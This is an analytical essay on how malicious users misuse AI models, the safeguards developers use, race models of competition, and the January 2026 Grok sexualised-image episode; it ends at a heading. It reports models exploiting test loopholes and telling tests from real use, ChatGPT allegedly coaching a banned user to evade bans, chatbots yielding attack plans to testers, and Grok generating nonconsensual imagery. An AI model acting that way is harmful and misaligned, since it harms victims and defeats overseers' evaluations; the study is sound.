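# How malicious users exploit AI models while developers race to build them

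## Who misuses AI models, how developers guard against it, and what can be known

AI models such as ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (SpaceXAI) write text and computer code, and some produce images. Many also work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps by running commands and using other software. Most of these abilities can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a program can help an engineer fix it or an attacker break in. Malicious users, or bad actors, are people and organisations that knowingly use a model to harm or deceive others. When a developer releases a model to the public, malicious users get it on the same day as everyone else.

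Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, compete closely and release new versions every few months. They also build the safeguards, which are measures that make a model harder to misuse. Safeguards cost money and can delay a launch, so competition could weaken them. Judging whether it does requires looking at particular models, dates and decisions, and depends on how much people outside the companies can find out about them.

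### The bad actors and what they do

The widest recent list of malicious users comes from Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which investigates abuse of Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists suspected state-sponsored hacking groups, criminals after money, companies that sell spyware, state propaganda institutions and individuals with a political cause. OpenAI's list from February 2026 is similar. It banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Individuals with a private grievance or a fixation on violence also misuse AI models.

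These groups are harder to tell apart than they used to be. In one espionage operation in Anthropic's report, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic's investigators write that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an attack, because one person with a model can now do work that used to need a skilled team.

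The documented kinds of abuse are these, starting with the seven "harm areas" into which Anthropic sorts its cases:

- Cyber operations: breaking into computer systems to spy, steal data or extort money.
- Influence operations: covert attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them.
- Surveillance: building systems that identify and monitor dissidents.
- Scams and fraud: fake dating apps, fake law firms, people posing as officials.
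- Biological misuse: seeking a model's help with dangerous biology.
- Conventional weapons development: using a model in the design of arms.
- Distillation: training one model on the answers of another, which passes on abilities but not necessarily safeguards.
- Theft and resale of access: stealing other people's accounts to run attacks at their expense.
- Sexual imagery: making intimate pictures of real people without consent, or abuse material involving children.
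- Planning violence: consulting a chatbot before an attack on people.

### Individuals who planned violence

The last item on that list involves the fewest people but has the most detailed public record, because courts and police have obtained the conversations. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home and shot dead five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, according to the Canadian authorities' account in CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, but she carried on with a second account. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for the company's failure to tell the police.

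Much of the rest is allegation. Survivors, relatives of the victims and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, and their complaint, amended on December 8, 2026, quotes from the chat logs. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claims that ChatGPT engaged with the attacker's fantasies of mass killing for more than a year, gave advice on weapons and, after she was banned, coached her on avoiding another ban. The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI's own investigators urged the company to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and that its leaders refused because they feared liability and damage to the company's valuation. OpenAI called the killings an "unspeakable tragedy". It had said in April that it had already improved its threat assessment and its detection of returning banned users. Quoted logs are better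 evidence than a lawyer's paraphrase, although the plaintiffs chose what to quote. It is less clear how much difference the chatbot made. US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, saying that she too talked with the attacker for months and advised her.

Florida prosecutors are investigating whether OpenAI committed a crime in connection with the shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, which killed two people and injured six. After an initial review of the chat logs, state attorney general James Uthmeier said the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT about weapons and timing, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Florida law treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal to it. On that basis, the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*,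 announced a criminal inquiry and a subpoena for OpenAI's policies on threats and on cooperation with police, going back to March 2024. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not responsible and "provided factual responses to questions", according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter*.

People who agree on what the logs contain can still disagree about uplift, which is how much a model increases the speed, scale or difficulty of what a bad actor can achieve. Uplift is small if the attacker could have found the same facts in a library or through a search engine. It may be larger if the model helped someone think through a plan over months, but the logs alone can't show what the attacker would have done without that help.

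Little evidence is available on the use of AI models in bombings. Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) covers a police raid on a "doomsday prepper's" apartment that forced the evacuation of 80 properties, but the headline is a question about ChatGPT's role. The evidence of what chatbots will produce on request is firmer. Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all of which had safeguards, and obtained a viable attack plan from each within 12 hours.

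### The safeguards, from training to use

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) groups the company's safeguards by the stage at which they act. The stages are pre-training, post-training, evaluation before release, and monitoring after release.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the enormous body of text that a model learns from in pre-training. This is the earliest safeguard and the hardest to add later, because changing the data properly means repeating pre-training, the most expensive part of building the model.

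Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training, the stage that shapes how it answers. People or other models grade its answers to harmful and harmless requests, and further training makes the better-graded kind of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says ChatGPT should refuse to give instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but should still discuss violence as history or news, without the operational detail. Refusals do stop some requests. ChatGPT declined to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, a request that looks much more like ordinary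 office work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that over 30 countries and international organisations advised on, point out that a model that refuses everything related to computer security also fails the people defending computers. A developer can retrain a model's refusals after launch, but must test each change because it may make other answers worse.

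Developers then test the model before release. Staff and outside specialists try to get dangerous help from it and estimate how much more a bad actor could do with that help. Developers use the results to decide which other safeguards the model needs, so the tests are much less useful after launch. The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

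Once it has the results, the developer decides who gets the model. The cautious option is restricted release, which gives access only to chosen or verified users. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers already limit certain cybersecurity and biology products to organisations they have vetted. The developer should make this choice at launch. It can widen access at any time, but narrowing it later means taking a product away from paying customers, and doesn't undo what bad actors have already done with the model.

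Using a model usually requires an account, and the developer can check who is asking for one. Identity checks tie an account to a real person or firm, and regional checks turn away users in countries where the developer does not offer its service. OpenAI also estimates which users are under 18 and plans to give them less practical information about weapons (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A developer can tighten such checks at any time, but they can miss a change in who is using an account. Several of the attackers in Anthropic's report used stolen access keys, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners.

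Once people are using the model, developers can screen its traffic with classifiers, which are separate programs that block or flag requests or answers that seem dangerous. Developers can adjust a classifier without retraining the model, so it is the natural place to make a quick fix. But to build a good classifier for a new danger, they need examples to train it on and a way to measure how often it blocks innocent users, so a company that wants one on launch day has to start building it earlier.

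Account monitoring is the last safeguard, and it usually involves human reviewers. It mostly catches people who have already started misusing a model, and a ban works only if the person can't come back. OpenAI describes automated systems that flag conversations or accounts, trained reviewers who read the flagged material in context, and bans that can extend to the user's other accounts. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar process, in which investigators also try to identify the user and use what they find to improve classifiers. Developers can add or improve these safeguards after launch. In late October 2026, more than eight months after Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seems to fixate on violence, and that the company might pause accounts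 after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

Checks, classifiers and bans also depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot stop a malicious user by closing an account.

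Competition affects safeguards differently depending on when they are introduced. Data filtering, refusal training and pre-release tests take time before a launch, so a developer with a rival close behind has a reason to cut them short. Classifiers and account checks can come later, so the same developer has a reason to put them off until it sees whether they are needed. A company that fixes a problem quickly deserves credit, but if it could build the safeguard in a few days, it could probably have had it ready at launch.

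### How good the evidence is

Most of what outsiders know about misuse comes from the developers' own threat reports, and Anthropic's report of September 2026 is one of the fullest. It covers activity involving the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Claude Fable and Mythos-class models apart from one case of distillation. It says that strong safeguards greatly reduce what those models will do in a cyberattack. These safeguards may well explain the finding, but so could a smaller number of users or undetected misuse.

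A developer can see misuse only on its own platform. If a criminal plans a fraud with one company's chatbot and writes the code with another's, each company's report will cover only part of the fraud, or neither will mention it. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI also tends to choose unusual cases. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that seems to have reached fairly few people and that the company singled out for its elaborate construction. A reader who treated such reports as a representative sample would probably greatly overestimate how inventive the average malicious user is.

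Nobody can work out from the case studies what share of users are malicious, or whether that share is rising. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that the harms from AI-generated content in scams, blackmail and intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity "remains limited". They find strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in cyberattacks, but leave open whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, since a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. Their report dates from February 2026, and Anthropic's later cases show more automation than it describes, but it is still hard to isolate the effect of AI. Anthropic's claim that a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert's judgement about something that did not happen.

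Counts exist for a few kinds of abuse. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse material, between January and June 2026. OpenAI also made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out that it gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests. One of the two news stories OpenAI offered in support concerns a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of planning to kill his son. A court process is under way, and his lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only the man's side of the conversation. Either more abuse or better detection would raise both totals. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not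 yet said which figures it will contain.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors with access to confidential records, arguing that the public has good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They say published information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld an unwelcome finding.

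The threat reports are still good evidence that a certain kind of abuse happened and roughly how, but poor evidence of how common it is. A company that describes how criminals used its product is admitting something against its own interest, even if it presents the story as a success for its investigators. Other sources also support some of the cases. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft published its own account of an intrusion method that appears in Anthropic's largest Russian case. Court filings have the opposite bias to company reports, since plaintiffs select what makes the developer look worst. The Government Accountability Office's test avoids both biases, but it involved investigators rather than real attackers.

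### What to ask of each case

Comparing cases requires the same facts about each, starting with the dates when the developer released the model, when somebody first abused it, and when the developer first restricted the abuse. Because the date of the first abuse is often unknown outside the company, a more practical measure is the time to restriction, which runs from the first public report of an abuse to the developer's first restriction that worked. This measure excludes failed restrictions because they can make a developer's record look better than it was. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's ban came eight months before the public heard anything, which would look like an excellent record if the user had not continued with another account.

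The safeguards in place on the day of release also matter. A developer that launched with none against a foreseeable abuse is in a different position from one whose safeguards a determined attacker got past, even if both took a week to respond. It also helps to know whether the missing safeguard was one that takes time to develop, like refusal training, or one the company could have switched on at once.

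Evidence of competitive pressure is the hardest to find. The best would be an internal document or staff testimony showing that a company shortened a test or dropped a safeguard because of a rival. A public policy that makes a safeguard depend on what other developers do is almost as good. A launch a few days after a competitor's is weak evidence, since companies that release a model every few months will often launch close together by chance. Evidence of a general commercial motive is weaker still. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept quiet to protect its valuation, but a company with no rivals might have done the same. Carelessness, a wish to save money and a sincere belief that users should have more freedom can also each produce a weak safeguard, and from outside they may look the same as haste.

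## How competition between developers could weaken safeguards: a formal model

Outsiders find it hard to tell when a developer is rushing, so it helps to predict how competition will affect safety, and under what conditions. Researchers have built mathematical models of this for more than a decade. Most concern a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, including developers, so they need some changes before they apply to fraud or blackmail.

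### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. A team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model uses these symbols:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI. Each team's c is a random draw between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
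- μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the gaps between teams are usually wide, and a team gains little by skipping precautions.
- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- c − s is the team's score. The team with the highest score wins, so each unit of safety costs a unit of speed.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team, from 0 to 1.

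The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety doesn't affect this risk. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

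### Two teams that know each other's strength

Take two teams whose capabilities are public, and call the difference between them Δ, the leader's lead. Suppose the leader chooses safety s₁. The follower is less capable by Δ, so it can win only by setting its own safety below s₁ − Δ. If it goes just below that level, it wins, and its expected payoff is about s₁ − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s₁(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s₁ and is then worth 1 − e to the follower. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

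s₁ − Δ > s₁(1 − e), which simplifies to s₁ > Δ/e.

If the leader set its safety level above Δ/e, the follower would have a reason to overtake it. Setting it lower would only add risk, since the leader is already winning. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1, which is the result in the paper.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
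| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

To check the second row, suppose the leader tried a safety level of 0.6. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff of about 0.4, but would get only 0.3 by losing. So it would cut its safety, and the leader would have to respond. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet, in which each team gives up a little safety at a time until neither gains by cutting more.

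The leader's own capability doesn't appear in the formula, so a very capable team with a rival just behind it takes as much risk as a weak team whose rival is equally close.

### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. Information also makes it more dangerous, which the authors found surprising. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

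| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A leader that can see every team's capability knows when a rival is close enough to threaten it, and cuts its safety in those races. Although more teams and more information generally increase the danger, both findings have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat a large field. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

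In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) conclude instead that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead in secret before its rival responds. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment and can react to each other, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low and hold back voluntarily when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

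The two results differ because each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses only once. A team can therefore use information to judge how close the race is, but not to respond to a rival that stops cooperating. Companies that release a model every few months are probably more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Where misuse differs

A disaster in the race model wipes out every team's payoff. But when a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud someone, the victim loses the money and the developer may lose nothing. Suppose that the lead is still 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, but a disaster takes only a tenth of the winner's prize and nothing from the loser. The follower now gets at least 0.9 by winning with no safeguards and 0.5 by losing, so it will drop every safeguard if that lets it win. The leader can then keep a safety level of only 0.2, equal to its lead, instead of 0.4. With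 a lead of 0.5, its safety level falls from 1 to 0.5. Low enmity helped in the original model because the follower preferred a safe rival to a risky win, and that preference disappears when somebody else bears the risk. The harms from many scams are diffuse, delayed and hard to trace to their source, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms have any of these features.

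Unlike the teams in the race model, developers can also add safeguards after release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market and reveals whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the firm can withdraw it, and pays for only part of the harm. A strong advantage to being first can push both firms to release too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But when private testing is unreliable, similar technologies can also lead firms to delay, because each would rather learn from the other's release. Likewise, a developer that sees criminals abuse a rival's model learns something about its own, so it has less of an excuse if it later releases a model with the same gap in its safeguards.

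Only the winner's safety counts in the race model, but a bad actor doesn't have to use the winner's model. If a task needs capability k, the safeguard that matters is the weakest one among all the models that can do it:

effective safety = the lowest s among models with c ≥ k.

If three models can all write a convincing scam message and have safety levels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, raising the first to 1 does nothing to stop a scammer who is willing to switch models. If only the first model can do some harder task, only its safeguards matter for that task until a rival can do it too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which includes a proposed minimum standard from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that safeguards vary greatly between companies and between kinds of danger, and warns that people refused by one model could look for another that will help them.

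Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled the effect of withholding a dangerous AI model and found that it delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. The baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. At those rates, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one within a year. Commey chose these numbers for illustration rather than measuring them. Restrictions delay opportunistic misusers the most because they have hardly any other way to get a similar model.

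### Why a company might pay for safety anyway

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, suggest this is because safety failures hurt companies in established industries. Customers avoid an unsafe product or pay less for it, the company's reputation suffers, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines or tighter rules.

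Askell and colleagues expect the same pressures to act on AI companies, but more weakly. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. But they also doubt that being first is always so valuable, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research, and they point out that the people who run and staff these companies care about more than profit, which mostly favours caution.

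They set the problem out as a game between two companies, each of which can be careful or careless. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it does better by being careful when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d,

where a is its payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game theory, contains an invented scenario about misuse in which two developers choose between strict and loose safeguards, and high-paying but risky customers go to the looser one. A developer does best if it alone is loose, next best if both are strict, worse if both are loose, and worst if it alone is strict. The scenario helps show what penalties would have to achieve, though it is not evidence about real companies. Suppose the four payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, in that order, and the rival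 is strict with probability p. The expected payoff is then 3p for being strict and 3p + 1 for being loose, so a developer does better with loose safeguards whatever its rival does.

Suppose courts now impose a penalty of 2 on any developer with loose safeguards. Loose safeguards are then worth only 3p − 1, so strict ones are always worth more. Customers may have a weaker effect, because they may punish a developer only for looking worse than its rival. If that reduces c from 4 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, loose safeguards are worth p + 1, and strict ones are worth more only if p is above one half. A developer that expects its rival to choose loose safeguards will then do the same, so concern for reputation, unlike liability, may work only if the developers trust each other.

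Concern for reputation also constrains some companies more than others. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) models an established company and a newcomer that attracts less attention from regulators and the public. The newcomer can avoid reputational damage with a lower level of safety, which makes it easier to enter the market.

Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider and several competing firms that build on its model, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The firms pay when a chatbot makes a costly mistake, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may still invest too little, because its fees don't capture all of the benefit. The analysis covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes, and the result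 only partly applies to misuse. A travel agency will pay for a model that doesn't give its customers bad legal advice, but it has little reason to pay for one that also refuses to help a blackmailer using a different account.

### Later models and an experiment

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, support the older finding about the number of firms. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. With enough competition, firms race even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. This result doesn't carry over well to misuse, because a company can avoid most of the harm from chatbot fraud by not making chatbots. The researchers are fairly hopeful about restraint.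 If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. The paper models three labs and separates the pressure to win from each lab's tendency to count only its own share of the danger it creates. Racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, while under a common rule they would take 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the pressure to win accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the two pressures. These figures come from an illustrative scenario about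 losing control of AI, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on misuse. They do suggest that making developers pay for harm would leave much of the pressure to race in place.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if they all published their research findings immediately, since nobody could get ahead. But immediate publication could increase misuse, because bad actors could read the findings too.

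*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence from real people. In the experiment, pairs of volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but added to that player's own risk of a setback. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, players were not more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

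Further analysis of 338 players found that they were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han call this analysis exploratory because they ran it after the planned tests found nothing. The effect of the opponent's last choice was consistent, but the effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The players also bore the risk themselves, and developers whose mistakes harm other people might be less careful.

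### Four predictions for the cases

1. Developers that are behind will launch with thinner safeguards. A follower in the race model can win only by giving up more safety than the leader does, and a newcomer has less reputation to lose. A trailing developer whose safeguards matched the leader's on launch day would count against this. Thin safeguards wouldn't prove that a race caused them, since a company that is behind may simply have less money and fewer safety staff.

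2. A leader will be more cautious when its lead is large. It can then afford longer tests or a restricted release, and should loosen its restrictions as rivals catch up. If it keeps them after a rival has released an equally capable model, something other than its lead must explain its caution.

3. Abuse will move to the least guarded model that is capable enough. When one developer tightens its safeguards, determined bad actors should turn up on other models, while many opportunistic ones give up. The prediction fails if determined bad actors stay with a well-guarded model when a weaker one would do the job.

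4. Developers will act fastest on abuse that costs them something. The time to restriction should depend more on lawsuits, regulators and important customers than on how many people the abuse has hurt. A quick and effective fix for abuse that had brought the developer no such trouble would be evidence against this.

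## Grok and the sexualised images of January 2026

In late December 2025, the social network X began letting users alter photographs by posting a short request to the chatbot Grok. Within days, people were using the feature on a huge scale to digitally undress real people, mostly women, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. X and Grok both belonged to xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 to compete with the leading AI developers. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and is called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

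Grok was much less popular than its rivals, so the first of the four predictions implies that it would launch with weak safeguards. The case is also unusually easy to study because anyone could count the images, whereas outsiders rarely see fraud or espionage while it is happening.

### Two weeks from flood to block

The feature reached X on December 29, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Use rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, about fourteen times as many. On December 31, Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content,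 was seeing roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the images it monitored, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

By January 3 the abuse was international news. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The model writes much of what that account posts, so the post may not have been a company statement.

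X introduced its first restriction on January 8 or 9 (sources differ, perhaps because of time zones), allowing only paying users to make images through Grok's account. Conger and colleagues say this greatly reduced the number of images. But subscribers could still digitally undress people, as Futurism pointed out, and the web version of Grok still made graphic images for free.

Late on January 14, xAI announced limits on image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026). X said that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

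The block only partly worked. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired journalists found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok.com, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Some of those images could have been old ones that nobody had removed, so the finding is better evidence of poor moderation than of a failed block.

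Counting from December 31, the time to restriction was 14 days for Grok's account on X. I don't count the earlier limit to paying users, because subscribers could still do what had caused the outcry, but someone who cares mainly about the number of images could argue for eight or nine days. For the app and website, the time was at least 22 days, since they still weren't effectively restricted when Conger and colleagues published on January 22.

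These figures make the company's response look faster than it was, because the abuse began before December. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that a June 2025 post complaining that Grok would undress photographs of real women drew more than 27 million views. Counting from that post, the company took between 198 and 227 days to impose restrictions, depending on the day in June. This is a better measure of how the company treated a known problem before it became a crisis than the 14-day figure, which measures the response to the crisis itself.

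Outside pressure probably sped up the response. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. California's attorney general announced another on January 14 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026), hours before the company announced its block. The timing could be a coincidence, since engineers who started in early January might have finished then anyway. The wording of the announcement is stronger evidence. Siddiqui and colleagues report that X promised to stop such images "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that US users could still make them in the Grok app afterwards. A company concerned mainly about the people in the photographs would have had little reason to limit the safeguard to places where the images were illegal.

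### How many images, and of whom

Two estimates of the scale appeared on January 22. Conger and colleagues estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated about three million sexualised images of men, women and children, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

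Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images. One model picked out those with women in them, and the other judged whether they were sexual. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. The CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images and used AI to help classify them, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It counted 12,995 as sexualised, a figure that appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled this up to all the images Grok had posted:

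12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimate | At least 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

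Chance explains almost none of the gap, because the sampling error for a random sample of this size is only about 30,000 images either way. The CCDH's two extra days don't explain it either, since its total is only about 200,000 images higher. The main difference is whose images each estimate counts. According to Newswav, almost two million of the CCDH's images showed women, which is close to the Times's minimum. The CCDH also defined "sexualised" broadly, including anyone in underwear or swimwear, while Conger and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative.

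For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud collected a third sample of 20,000 images that Grok made between December 25 and January 1. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying these percentages gives about 43% for women, compared with 41% in the Times's analysis and a little over 40% in the CCDH's. The CCDH has a long-running legal dispute with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech, so it helps that two other groups found similar figures for women.

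None of the three could measure consent. If a man asked for a picture of himself in a bikini as a joke about Musk's, the CCDH's total would include it. But all three counted only what Grok's account posted publicly on X, so they missed everything that people made in the app or on the website. Three million is therefore neither the number of victims nor an upper limit on the abuse.

The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on 101 images in the sample. Even if every image was classified correctly, sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and it's hard to judge someone's age from a picture. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. The CCDH's category includes children in swimwear, so some of the images probably don't meet the legal definition, which varies between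 countries. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but that figure covers all images, sexual or not.

The evidence of illegal material is firmer outside X. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery and works to have it removed, reported that people had used the standalone Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Such images are also harder to catch than older abuse material. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that platforms usually find older material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, which has no match for a newly made picture.

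Other AI products have this problem too. OpenAI's reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material point to a steady stream of attempted or actual abuse, although a report doesn't necessarily mean that a model produced an image. Grok stood out for how public and how easy the abuse was. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those were videos, and probably more explicit than most of Grok's pictures, so the totals aren't directly comparable. But people had to seek out that site, whereas Grok posted its pictures on a network that many of the victims used themselves.

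### Did competition weaken the safeguards?

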